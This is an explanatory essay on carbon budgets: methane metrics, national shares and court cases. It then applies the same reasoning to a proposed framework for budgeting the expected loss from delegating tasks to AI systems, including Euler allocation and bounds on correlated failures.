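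The error becomes serious when methane emissions level off or fall. In *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants*, Allen, Shine and colleagues (2018) examined scenarios in which governments cut emissions sharply. In the four most ambitious scenarios, temperatures largely stopped rising, but people then emitted the equivalent of almost another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, measured by GWP100. A cumulative budget in those units would have counted all of it as further warming.

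Allen and colleagues proposed a different conversion, called GWP*. A new, steady source of methane raises the stock and holds it at the higher level, much as a single release of carbon dioxide does. They therefore equate a permanent increase of one tonne of methane a year with a one-off release of 100 × 28 = 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, spread over 20 years. Cain (2018), in *A new way to assess ‘global warming potential’ of short-lived pollutants*, compares a herd of cows that stays the same size to a power station that has closed. Both caused warming that persists, but neither adds much more. A carbon tax based on GWP100 would still charge the farmer every year, but not the owner of the closed power station.

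Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, later added a small charge for steady emissions, to cover the slow warming that continues while the ocean adjusts. With a GWP100 of 28, the revised formula is:

carbon dioxide equivalent = 28 × (4 × methane this year − 3.75 × methane 20 years ago)

*Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021) applies it to three sources that each now emit one tonne of methane a year but have different emission histories.

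| Source | GWP100 | GWP*, first 20 years | GWP*, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has long emitted 1 tonne a year | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| Rose from 0 to 1 tonne a year | 28 | 112 | 7 |
| Fell from 2 to 1 tonne a year | 28 | −98 | 7 |

The values are in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. GWP100 overstates the effect of the long-established source by a factor of four and understates the effect of the new source by the same factor. It also does not reflect the cooling that follows when a source halves its emissions.

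GWP* predicts warming well. Allen and colleagues used a simple climate model to estimate how much different regions had contributed to warming up to 2012, and compared the estimates with each region's cumulative emissions. Emissions calculated with GWP* predicted the contributions with a typical error of 2%, compared with just over 9% for GWP100.

Adding up all the past changes in a rate gives the current rate, so GWP* does not make methane fit a cumulative budget. In the original version of GWP*, a country's cumulative methane total equals its average emissions over the past 20 years multiplied by 2,800. A cap on that total therefore limits the rate of emissions, even though it is expressed in the units of a budget. The revised version includes a small term for steady emissions, and only that term accumulates.

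### Whether GWP* is fair

Because GWP* depends on past emissions, it can favour countries that have polluted heavily for a long time. *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level* (Rogelj and Schleussner, 2019) compared methane emissions per person in 2015 using GWP100 and the original GWP*.

| Country | GWP100 (tonnes per person) | GWP* (tonnes per person) |
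|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |

China emitted far less methane per person than New Zealand, but its emissions had grown over the previous 20 years, so under GWP* it appears to be the worse polluter. Rogelj and Schleussner call this grandfathering, giving the largest future shares to those who took the largest shares in the past. They also warn that if New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it would gain a credit worth about two and a half times its 2015 carbon dioxide emissions, which it might use to avoid cutting carbon dioxide. They recommend using GWP* only for the world as a whole.

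Cain, Shine and colleagues reply that a metric should describe warming accurately and leave governments to decide who should pay for it. They add that the critics hold methane to a stricter standard than carbon dioxide, since nobody proposes making countries undo all the warming from their past carbon dioxide emissions. Rogelj and Schleussner rejected this defence in a reply published in 2021.

The unfairness comes from starting the count today. Suppose a rich country has emitted 1 million tonnes of methane a year for 50 years, while a poor country with the same population has emitted 0.2 million a year and now doubles that to 0.4 million. For the next 20 years, the revised GWP* counts the rich country's methane as 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the poor country's as nearly 24 million, although the poor country still emits less than half as much methane. Starting the count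 50 years ago with the same formula gives totals, at the end of those 20 years, of about 2,590 million tonnes for the rich country and 970 million for the poor one. The objection still matters in practice, because a country with high past emissions has good reason to prefer a recent starting date.

The IPCC's report recommends no particular metric and treats fairness as a question about how people use metrics, according to Collins and Frame (2021) in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*. Frame helped to develop GWP*, so he is hardly neutral. Governments agreed in 2018 to report their emissions using GWP100, with the option of adding other metrics. They were still discussing which metric to use five years later, according to a report by the United Nations climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2023).

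### Aerosols, which cool

Aerosols, such as those formed from the sulphur dioxide released by burning coal and oil, have the opposite effect. Forster and colleagues estimate the total aerosol forcing at −0.96 watts per square metre, with a range of −1.58 to −0.40.

Rain washes most aerosols out of the air within days or weeks, so their cooling effect changes almost as soon as emissions do. In 2020 new limits on sulphur in ship fuel cut sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes a year. Forster and colleagues estimate that falling sulphur emissions from all sources added about 0.1 watts per square metre of forcing between 2020 and 2025. A lasting increase of that size is equivalent to about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or two and a half years of the world's emissions, using Allen and colleagues' conversion and the IPCC's central values.

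On the same conversion, today's aerosols hide the warming from roughly 1,050 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A budget could not safely count them as a credit, because a country that released sulphur to offset its carbon dioxide would have to keep releasing sulphur for centuries, and the hidden warming would appear soon after it stopped. An AI system that catches other systems' mistakes would pose a similar problem for a budget on delegation. It reduces harm only while it runs, so an office that delegated more because of it would be exposed to the uncaught mistakes as soon as the system failed.

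The carbon dioxide budget instead assumes a future path for methane and aerosols, because they also affect peak warming. Allen and colleagues found that cumulative carbon dioxide alone predicted peak warming across their scenarios with a typical error of 0.13°C. When they added the average forcing from everything else in the 20 years before the peak, the error fell to about 0.02°C. Setting a carbon dioxide budget therefore requires predicting what else people will emit decades later, which is why the 1.5°C budget can shift by about 200 billion tonnes in either direction.

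For higher limits the effect can be even larger. Environmental Research Letters' *Focus on Cumulative Emissions, Global Carbon Budgets* (2015) includes a study by Rogelj and colleagues of the budget for a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C. Their standard case allowed about 1,250 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2100. Extreme assumptions about soot and sulphur changed this by only about 5% in either direction. Very strict methane cuts raised it by 25%, while no methane cuts lowered it by 40%. The 40% reduction is about 500 billion tonnes, or more than eleven years of carbon dioxide emissions at the 2026 rate.

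## Dividing the carbon budget among countries

Physics cannot determine how much of the global carbon budget each country should get. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever country emits it, so any division of the same total leads to about the same temperature.

No global agreement assigns national shares. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a temperature limit, well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, and lets each country decide what to contribute. Researchers, governments and courts have therefore had to work out national shares themselves.

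### Rules for sharing

Most proposals start from a country's share of the world's emissions or its share of the world's people. Sharing by emissions is the grandfathering that Rogelj and Schleussner criticised in the case of methane. Sharing by population gives every person the same amount. With eight colleagues, Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, put both rules on a single scale:

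share of the budget = (1 − w) × share of emissions + w × share of population

The weight w runs from 0, which divides the budget by emissions alone, to 1, which divides it by population alone.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people and produces about 13% of its fossil carbon dioxide. India has about 18% of the people and produces about 8%. The table applies these percentages to the Global Carbon Project's budget of 1,055 billion tonnes for 2°C, counted from January 2026. The years show how long each share would last at current emissions. The table does not account for differences in deforestation.

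| Rule | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| By emissions (w = 0) | 137 billion tonnes, 24 years | 84 billion tonnes, 24 years |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 90 billion tonnes, 16 years | 137 billion tonnes, 40 years |
| By population (w = 1) | 42 billion tonnes, 7.5 years | 190 billion tonnes, 55 years |

If the 150 billion tonnes remaining for 1.5°C were divided equally per person, the United States would use up its share in about one year and India in about eight.

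If each country picked the rule that suits it best, the United States would claim 137 billion tonnes and India 190 billion. Their combined claims would be at least 40% more than any single rule in the table would give them, and the excess would have to come out of other countries' shares. Raupach and Davis suggest that a government test its own claim by asking whether it would accept the global outcome if every other country reasoned the same way.

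Contraction and convergence, which Aubrey Meyer set out in a book of that name in 2000, is a gradual compromise. World emissions shrink along an agreed path while emissions per person in every country move towards the same level by an agreed date. The later that date, the more extra emissions the rich countries get. Suppose people in a rich country emit 15 tonnes each a year, people in a poor country emit 2, and emissions per person in the rich country fall to 2 in a straight line. Each of its residents will have emitted 65 tonnes more than a resident of the poor country if this takes ten years, and 195 tonnes more if it takes thirty. Raupach and Davis regard their formula, which divides the total without assuming any particular path, as a simplified version of this scheme.

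Under an ability-to-pay rule, richer countries get less of the budget because they can better afford to do without it. If two countries have equal populations and one has twice the income of the other, dividing the budget in inverse proportion to income would give the richer country a third and the poorer one two thirds. Income can also raise a rich country's share, depending on where it enters the formula. Raupach and Davis, for example, tried replacing each country's share of emissions with its share of world GDP. The results changed only moderately, since rich countries also tend to emit a lot.

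### Where to start counting

Historical responsibility means counting what countries have already emitted. In 2009, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of nine scientists that advises the German government, calculated how this would change national shares. Its report *Solving the climate dilemma* divides a global budget for fossil carbon dioxide among countries in proportion to population and compares the results for two starting dates.

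In the version WBGU recommended, the count starts in 2010. The world could emit 750 billion tonnes by 2050 and have a 67% chance of staying within 2°C. That comes to about 110 tonnes per person, or 2.7 tonnes a year. In the other version, the count starts in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report and governments could no longer claim they didn't know about the problem. The total is 1,100 billion tonnes, for a 75% chance, and each country subtracts what it emitted between 1990 and 2009 from its share.

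| Country | Budget for 2010–2050, counting from 2010 | Budget for 2010–2050, counting from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | −56 |
| Germany | 9.0 | −0.9 |
| China | 148 | 164 |
| India | 133 | 156 |

Counting from 1990, the United States, Germany and Russia had already exceeded their carbon budgets. WBGU called such countries "carbon-bankrupt". They could have kept emitting only by buying allowances from countries with a surplus.

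The two versions also use different odds, but the dates matter far more. With 67% odds in both, counting from 1990 would have given the United States a budget of about −49 billion tonnes. The change of dates therefore reduces its budget by about 84 billion tonnes, and the stricter odds reduce it by only another 7 billion.

WBGU preferred 2010 because it thought the earlier date, which would have greatly restricted industrialised countries, would be politically difficult to carry through. It proposed instead that these countries pay compensation for their emissions since 1990, to help poorer countries adapt to climate change and protect their forests. *Solving the climate dilemma* (2009), a commentary on the proposal by the advocacy group EcoEquity, called this an odd model of historical responsibility. The criticism is fair for the allocation of tonnes, since the recommended version ignores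 everything that countries emitted before 2010. Only the compensation would have addressed historical responsibility, and its size was still open to negotiation.

Each country's share also depends on which year's population figures are used. India had 16% of the world's people in 1990 and 18% in 2010, so using the 2010 figures would give it 15 billion tonnes more of a 750 billion tonne budget. A later year favours countries whose populations are growing. WBGU saw an argument for fixing the year in advance, because a country whose population kept growing would then have to spread the same budget over more people.

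### What the shares would demand

Raupach and Davis calculated how fast emissions would have to fall under each rule. They started from a budget of 1,400 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide after 2012, for a 50% chance of staying within 2°C. If a country's share would last 40 years at its current emissions, cuts of 2.5% a year, starting immediately, would keep it within that share. But growth in emissions takes time to reverse, because power stations and factories run for decades. Allowing for this more than doubled the required rate of decline, to 5.5% a year for the world.

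Under equal shares per person, North America would eventually have had to cut its emissions by more than 15% a year and Africa by 1.4%. When emissions and population had equal weight, North America's required rate was much lower than the average of its rates under the two extremes. It was only about 30% higher than under sharing by emissions, while Africa's was about 70% lower. This is because the required rate depends on how long a share lasts. In the example above, going halfway from emissions to population shortens the life of the American share by a third, from 24 years to 16, and going the rest of the way cuts those 16 years by more than half.

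The choice of rule made little difference to China, which would have had to cut emissions by about 8% a year in any case. Its emissions per person were close to the world average, so its shares of world emissions and population were similar. Mexico was so close to the average that the rule made almost no difference to it.

### Britain's five-year budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the British government to set a legal limit on the country's net greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, twelve years before it begins. The government's *Carbon Budgets* lists seven of these limits, from 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2008–12 down to 535 million for 2038–42. The House of Commons approved the latest on 24 June 2026 by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

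Britain based this number on its target of net zero by 2050, not on a share of a global budget. The energy secretary, Miliband (2026), presented the draft as the next interim target on the way there. Politicians had chosen the 2050 target, and the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, then looked for a practicable way to meet it. The committee recommended 535 million tonnes. Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) summarises the committee's advice, which centres on a "Balanced Pathway" to net zero and its effects on costs, investment, businesses and workers.

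That political choice affected the earlier limits. The sixth budget, the first that the government set after Parliament adopted the net zero target in 2019, is 965 million tonnes. That is 44% less than the fifth budget of 1,725 million, even though the sixth also covers Britain's share of international flights and shipping.

Argus Media reports that the British government considers the seventh budget "consistent with the Paris Agreement". An equal share per person would support that claim for a limit of 2°C but not for 1.5°C. Britain has about 0.8% of the world's people, so its share would be about 1.2 billion tonnes of the remaining budget for 1.5°C and 8.4 billion of the budget for 2°C. Its limits for 2028 to 2042 add up to 3.2 billion tonnes. The comparison is rough because these limits include methane and other gases, but the total is far above the 1.5°C share and far below the 2°C share.

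Each of these budgets is closer to a rate limit than to a cumulative budget. The seventh, for example, allows an average of 107 million tonnes a year, and another budget will follow it. Together, the budgets add up to a finite total only if the limits keep falling until net emissions reach zero.

### The German constitutional case

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on several complaints against the country's Climate Change Act, which set yearly emission limits up to 2030. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the legislature had adopted the Paris Agreement's temperature limit as its goal. To judge whether the permitted emissions were compatible with that limit, the court had to convert it into an amount of emissions.

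It used a national budget from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, another panel of professors. The IPCC had estimated that from 2018 the world could emit 420 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 billion for the same chance of staying within 2°C. The panel chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population in 2016, which came to 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The midpoint of the two global figures is 795 billion tonnes, and 1.1% of that is 8.7 billion. Subtracting the 1.5 billion or so that Germany emitted in 2018 and 2019 leaves about 7.2 billion, roughly in line with the panel's figure.

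This number came from a global total, but somebody also had to choose the temperature limit, the odds of staying within it and the rule for sharing the total among countries. The sharing rule alone could have changed the result by more than the largest single scientific uncertainty the court cited. Germany produces almost 2% of the world's emissions, so sharing by emissions would have given it nearly 16 billion tonnes from 2018 instead of 8.7 billion. The uncertainty, in how strongly the climate responds, was 400 billion tonnes in either direction for the world, and Germany's 1.1% share of that is 4.4 billion.

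The judges accepted that other rules were possible and that the constitution does not prescribe one. They added that the legislature could not choose a share of the budget arbitrarily, or escape its duty by arguing that nobody can determine the right share. Germany also could not excuse itself by pointing to its small part of total emissions, because countries will make cuts only if they trust others to do the same.

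The legal limits up to 2030 allowed just over 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would leave less than 1 billion of the estimated budget of 6.7 billion. The government argued that the estimates were too uncertain to support any conclusion. The court replied that the true budget could just as well be smaller. It did not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact benchmark, so it did not find the 2030 limits too high. But it held that the legislature must take such estimates into account when the damage could be irreversible.

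The complainants won on a different point, that the act did not adequately specify how reductions would continue from 2031. Emissions up to 2030 would use up much of the budget, whatever its precise size. People might then face severe restrictions on ordinary life, since almost everything they do still involves some carbon dioxide. In a passage quoted by Clean Energy Wire, the judges reasoned that one generation may not use up large parts of the budget with mild cuts and leave drastic ones to the next. This argument requires only good evidence that the budget is finite and running low, not an exact figure.

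### The Swiss case in Strasbourg

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy put them at risk of dying in heatwaves. The judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had failed to quantify limits on national emissions "through a carbon budget or otherwise" (quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss climate verdict*).

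Switzerland had argued in its defence that no agreed method exists for calculating a national budget, according to KlimaSeniorinnen's *Rule 9 submission* (2025), which the association sent to the body that oversees compliance. Switzerland was right about this, but the judges did not accept it as a reason to have no budget at all. They also did not set one themselves, either by calculating it from a global total or by choosing it for political reasons. They held that national authorities have direct democratic legitimacy and are generally better placed than an international court to weigh local needs, although the court can still review what they decide. Switzerland therefore has to set the budget itself.

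The two sides still disagree about what the judgment requires. Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9.2* (January 2025) argued, on behalf of 33 organisations, that Switzerland must quantify a fair share of a global budget for 1.5°C. A legal opinion for the association, KlimaSeniorinnen (2025), describes the duty as a carbon budget "or equivalent methodology" and argues that it applies independently of the Paris Agreement. The words "or otherwise" seem to let a country set its total by another method, as Britain does. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, supervises compliance but does not prescribe specific measures.

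### Measurement, attribution and a starting date

Applying a sharing rule requires measuring emissions at their source. This is fairly easy for fossil fuels because nearly all their carbon becomes carbon dioxide, so records of how much coal, oil and gas a country burns give a good estimate. Emissions from clearing land are much harder to measure. They made up 526 of the 1,922 billion tonnes that people emitted between 1870 and 2012, but Raupach and Davis left them out of the national shares, partly because the figures for individual regions are even less certain than the global one. Including them would make a large difference to tropical countries that are still clearing forest.

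Dividing the budget also requires a rule for assigning each tonne of emissions to a country. If a Chinese steelworks makes beams for a bridge in Britain, the usual method assigns the emissions to China, where they occur, while consumption-based accounting assigns them to Britain. Raupach and Davis found that consumption-based accounting lowered China's recent emissions total by up to 20% but had little effect on the cuts each country would have to make. Emissions from a plane over the Atlantic occur in no country's territory. Britain began to count its share of such emissions only in its sixth budget, and the German limits up to 2030 exclude them.

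Countries must also agree on a starting date, and an early date is useful only if records go back that far. Finally, they need a way to handle revisions to the global budget. If an agreement gave each country a fixed number of tonnes, countries would have to reopen it after every revision. If it gave each country a fixed percentage, the tonnages would adjust automatically. In *The cumulative carbon budget and its implications*, Millar, Allen and colleagues favour a related approach, in which climate policies tighten or relax automatically as scientists measure how much the planet has warmed.

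Delegation to AI has no equivalent of the fuel records used to estimate countries' emissions. Suppose a bank uses a software company's product to reject loan applications, and the product runs on an AI developer's model. The delegation could be counted against any of the three, and a scheme that issued permits for AI risk would need a rule for deciding which. Few organisations have recorded when they handed over each task. Those that automated early would also have good reason to want the count to start today, just as the United States and Germany had good reason in 2009 to want emissions counted only from then on.

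## A proposal to budget the risk of delegating to AI

The Delegation Risk Framework is a website, titled Delegation Risk, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that builds software for estimation and forecasting. The site treats risk as a resource that an organisation can measure and budget, like computing power or money. Its budget would limit the loss that an organisation should expect from handing tasks to AI, rather than the number of tasks.

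According to Delegation Risk's *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen wrote most of the site's roughly 100,000 words in a few days, with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He calls it exploratory writing. Experts have not reviewed most of it, some of the numbers and citations may be wrong, and nobody has tested the framework at scale on AI systems. Gooen is unlikely to test it soon. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), he announced that QURI, the institute he founded in 2019, would stop new research and that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. His list of projects that QURI will maintain or close does not include the framework.

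The proposal is still worth examining because it offers a common unit for very different tasks and applies mathematics from finance that banks already use.

### Expected loss as a unit

The framework measures what it calls delegation risk, which is the expected loss from handing over a task:

expected loss = sum of (probability of each harm × damage from that harm)

Delegation Risk's *Core Concepts* gives the example of an employee who can write cheques. There is a 1% chance of a clerical error costing $1,000, a 0.1% chance of an unauthorised payment of $50,000 and a 0.01% chance of a $500,000 fraud. These contribute $10, $50 and $50 to an expected loss of $110, although the employer will usually lose nothing and very occasionally lose far more.

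In the overview of Delegation Risk, Gooen applies the same calculation to an AI research assistant with three components.

| Component | Possible harm | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks private data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
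| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong component | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The total is $1,770. If the organisation accepts up to $2,000 a month, the assistant fits within the budget, and the code deployer uses more than half of it.

This unit fixes the problem with counting tasks, which gave an email and a financial trade the same weight. The budget is monthly, so the probabilities must be monthly too, but the example does not specify their time period. If 5% were the chance of a bug in each deployment rather than each month, and the system deployed code twenty times a month, buggy code alone would cost an expected $20,000 a month.

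Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Gooen adds a program that stops 99% of malicious code, reducing the expected loss from such code from $100 to $1. The total should fall to $1,671, but he gives $671, which leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code. He then compares the resulting yearly loss, about $8,000, with the $10,000 expected from a nuclear plant that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. With the correct total, the research assistant's expected loss is about $20,000 a year, twice the plant's. Delegation Risk's *Glossary* gives the typical target for reactor core damage as one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year, which would put the plant's expected loss at $100,000 to $1 million.

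It is harder to decide what to compare the loss with. Carbon accounts can start from zero because an unbuilt power station emits nothing, but a task that isn't delegated to AI still has to be done by people, who also make mistakes. Suppose human programmers would deploy buggy code 8% of the time, for an expected loss of $1,600. Delegating the job to the AI system would then reduce the expected loss by $600, even though it would use $1,000 of the budget. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a toll on each action of an AI agent, based on the action's risk relative to a safe default fixed by contract. Chen acknowledges that the toll depends on which default is chosen.

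Expected loss also leaves out the benefits of delegation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs both and finds that delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile even if the AI system's aims differ considerably from its user's, provided the system judges the facts better or has options the user lacks. Carbon budgets likewise ignore what people gain from burning fuel. Trade in emission permits partly makes up for this, because people who gain more from emitting a tonne will pay more for the right to do so.

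### The parts borrowed from carbon budgets

Delegation Risk Framework starts from a carbon budget of 400 billion tonnes for limiting warming to 1.5°C, counted from 2023. Forster and colleagues' latest estimate is equivalent to only about 255 billion tonnes from that date, but the design does not depend on the number. In the proposal, somebody first sets a total for acceptable AI risk and divides it among sectors such as healthcare and finance. Each sector then divides its share among organisations, and so on down to single systems.

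Gooen adapts the rules for sharing carbon among countries to divide the risk budget. One version gives each AI system an equal allowance, just as the per-person carbon rule gives each person an equal share. He objects that systems differ in what they can do and what people use them for. An owner could also double the allowance by splitting one system into two.

Organisations could then trade permits. Suppose a hospital can cut its expected loss by $1 million by spending $200,000 on safety, while a software company would have to spend $800,000 for the same cut. If the hospital makes the cut and sells its spare permits to the company for $500,000, each is $300,000 better off and the total expected loss is the same as if the company had made the cut. But trading works as intended only if a dollar of expected loss, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, is equally harmful whoever is responsible for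 it. If many organisations sold their permits to one large company, a single failure there could do damage that would not occur if the same risk were spread widely.

Outside auditors would check the claims, because self-reported safety is unreliable. The available methods for measuring risk are all less reliable than a record of fuel burned. Direct testing is accurate but incomplete, for example, and counting incidents reveals a risk only after it has done damage. Gooen also discusses a tax on each unit of risk, which would leave the total uncapped, and offsets, which would let an organisation pay for safety measures elsewhere. Offsets would raise the same doubts as in carbon markets about whether the measures would have happened anyway and whether they last.

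He names four obstacles that are worse for AI than for carbon. No sensor measures risk, so the numbers depend on expert judgement. AI systems change quickly, and one that is safe today may be dangerous after an upgrade or at a larger scale. It is unclear who owns a risk, as with the bank's loan rejections. And without international agreement, companies could move to the country with the most lenient rules.

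Gooen therefore suggests that a single organisation start on its own. It would cap its total expected loss per month, divide the cap among teams and let them trade their shares. It would report to its leadership every quarter, hire an outside auditor every year, and cut the cap by 10% a year as safety improves.

### How a falling yearly cap becomes a cumulative budget

A monthly cap limits the rate of expected loss but not the total. An organisation that stays at $2,000 a month accepts an expected loss of $24,000 in a year and $2.4 million in a century.

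The yearly cut changes this. In Delegation Risk's *Euler Allocation*, Gooen uses a budget of $10 million a year as an example. If it falls by 10% every year, the amounts form a geometric series:

10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100 million

| Year | Cap for that year ($ million) | Total allowed so far ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65.1 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 87.8 |
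| 50 | 0.06 | 99.5 |

The organisation's expected losses cannot exceed $100 million in total, however long it exists. A rate limit that tightens by a constant percentage for ever is therefore also a cumulative budget, although Gooen does not draw this conclusion. But if the organisation stopped tightening the cap when it reached $1 million a year, after about 22 years, total expected losses would grow without limit. The framework does not guarantee a finite total, because it allows a budget to loosen if there is a justification.

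The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar calculation for the risk that humanity destroys its long-term potential. In his book *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, he calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future". At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks from all future centuries would add up to 10%, and the probability of surviving forever would be about 90.5%.

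A limit on the total makes more sense for Ord's risk than for most of the losses in Gooen's examples. A company that earns enough each year to cover $10 million in losses can bear them indefinitely, so a rate limit is enough, as it is for methane. Extinction is irreversible, so every century's risk counts towards the same total. Gooen's cap covers both kinds of loss with one number, although only irreversible harm needs a permanent total.

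### Dividing the total with Euler allocation

Dividing a budget for expected loss is simple. In the $10 million example, the research and engineering divisions each get $4 million and operations gets $2 million. Further splitting gives $800,000 to a component that generates code. If the losses are independent, each component's share of the total is its expected loss.

But expected loss doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Delegation Risk's *The Insurer's Dilemma* compares two contractors who each have an expected loss of $50,000. The first can cost the client at most $100,000, and the second $10 million. If each contractor causes either the maximum loss or none, the first has a 50% chance of causing a loss and the second a 0.5% chance. A business with $1 million in the bank would survive the first contractor's worst failure but go bankrupt after the second's.

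Banks therefore often measure the risk of large losses instead, which makes division harder because losses in one place may coincide with gains in another. Euler allocation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, solves this with the formula

R = Σ xᵢ · ∂R/∂xᵢ

R is the total risk and xᵢ is the size of position i, such as the money a bank has put into one company's shares. The derivative ∂R/∂xᵢ is how fast the total risk rises as that position grows. Multiplying xᵢ by this derivative gives the position's share of the risk.

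Suppose a bank measures risk by the standard deviation of its profits, which is the typical size of their swings. It holds two unrelated positions with standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million. Their swings partly cancel, so the total risk is √(3² + 4²) = $5 million, less than their $7 million sum. Euler allocation assigns 3² ÷ 5 = $1.8 million to the first position and 4² ÷ 5 = $3.2 million to the second, which add up to $5 million. A more obvious method assigns each position the amount by which total risk would fall if the bank sold only that position. This gives $1 million and $2 million, leaving $2 million of the total unassigned.

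Tasche (2007) explains in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that the Euler shares of a smooth risk measure add up to the total if and only if risk scales in proportion to size, so that doubling every position doubles the total. The standard deviation scales this way. If the risk were the square of a position's size, x², the slope would be 2x, and the Euler formula, size times slope, would give x × 2x = 2x², twice the actual risk.

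AI risk may fail the test by growing either faster or more slowly than use. In the earlier example of an office that lets AI both write letters and check them, the harm depends on the product of the two delegations. Doubling both quadruples the harm, and Euler allocation assigns all of it to the writing and then all of it again to the checking. By contrast, if engineers fix a fault everywhere after its first failure, twice as many tasks may cause far less than twice as much damage.

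The formula also needs each component's size to vary smoothly. A bank can sell half its shares in a company, but an AI system either has the password to a customer database or does not. In Delegation Risk, Gooen acknowledges that AI lacks a suitable risk measure. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, for example, sort models into tiers. A tiered measure has a slope of zero within each tier and no defined slope at the boundaries, so Euler allocation would give every component a share of zero or no answer.

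Even when the risk measure is smooth, Tasche assumes that the probabilities of different gains and losses stay fixed as the positions change size. Those probabilities would change if the developer replaced the model every few months. Delegation Risk's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* says that researchers would still have to develop, among other things, a risk measure that scales proportionally, and that this approach had notable failures in finance in 2008.

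### What adds up when systems fail together

Expected losses add up without Euler allocation, even when failures are correlated. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage, an expected loss of $10,000 each. If they always fail together, there is a 1% chance of losing $2 million, so the combined expected loss is $20,000. It is also $20,000 if they fail independently.

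Correlation between failures changes the expected loss if a joint failure does extra damage. Suppose that losing both systems at once costs $5 million, which is $3 million more than losing them separately, because neither can cover for the other. If failures are independent, both systems fail at once only one time in 10,000, so the extra $3 million raises the expected loss from $20,000 to $20,300. If they always fail together, the expected loss is $50,000. This difference matters for AI systems that share a model, because they may well share its faults.

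When even one failure would be a disaster, an organisation may care more about the chance of any failure than about the average cost. The chance that at least one task fails is at most the sum of the tasks' separate chances of failing. For 1,000 tasks that each have a 0.0001 chance of failing, it is at most 0.1.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 0.1 |
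| Independent | about 0.095 |
| All at once or none | 0.0001 |

The sum is 0.1 in each case. An organisation that will accept a 10% chance of at least one failure can therefore give each task an allowance equal to its chance of failure and stop delegating when the allowances add up to 0.1. It does not need to know how the failures are related. Ord's percentages work the same way. They add up to 10%, and the true chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%.

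This guarantee makes the budget cautious. If all 1,000 tasks would fail together or not at all, the budget overstates the chance of a failure by a factor of 1,000. The bound also becomes useless once the sum reaches 1, because no probability can exceed 1. For 20,000 tasks with the same individual risk, the sum is 2, although the chance of a failure would be about 86% if the tasks were independent.

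The bound also does not solve the problem of the office letters. It allows for failures that coincide, but each probability must still be correct once all the delegations are in place. If a person misses a bad letter 1% of the time and an AI checker misses one 5% of the time, replacing the person with the checker raises the risk of every letter the writing system drafts. The organisation would then have to revise the allowances it had already charged.

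### A working budget for privacy

Computer scientists already use a cumulative budget of this kind in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person in it. The US Census Bureau used this method for the 2020 census. The operator of a database adds random noise to each answer, so that including or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) thus limits the privacy loss from that answer. When the operator gives several answers, the sum of their ε values limits the combined loss.

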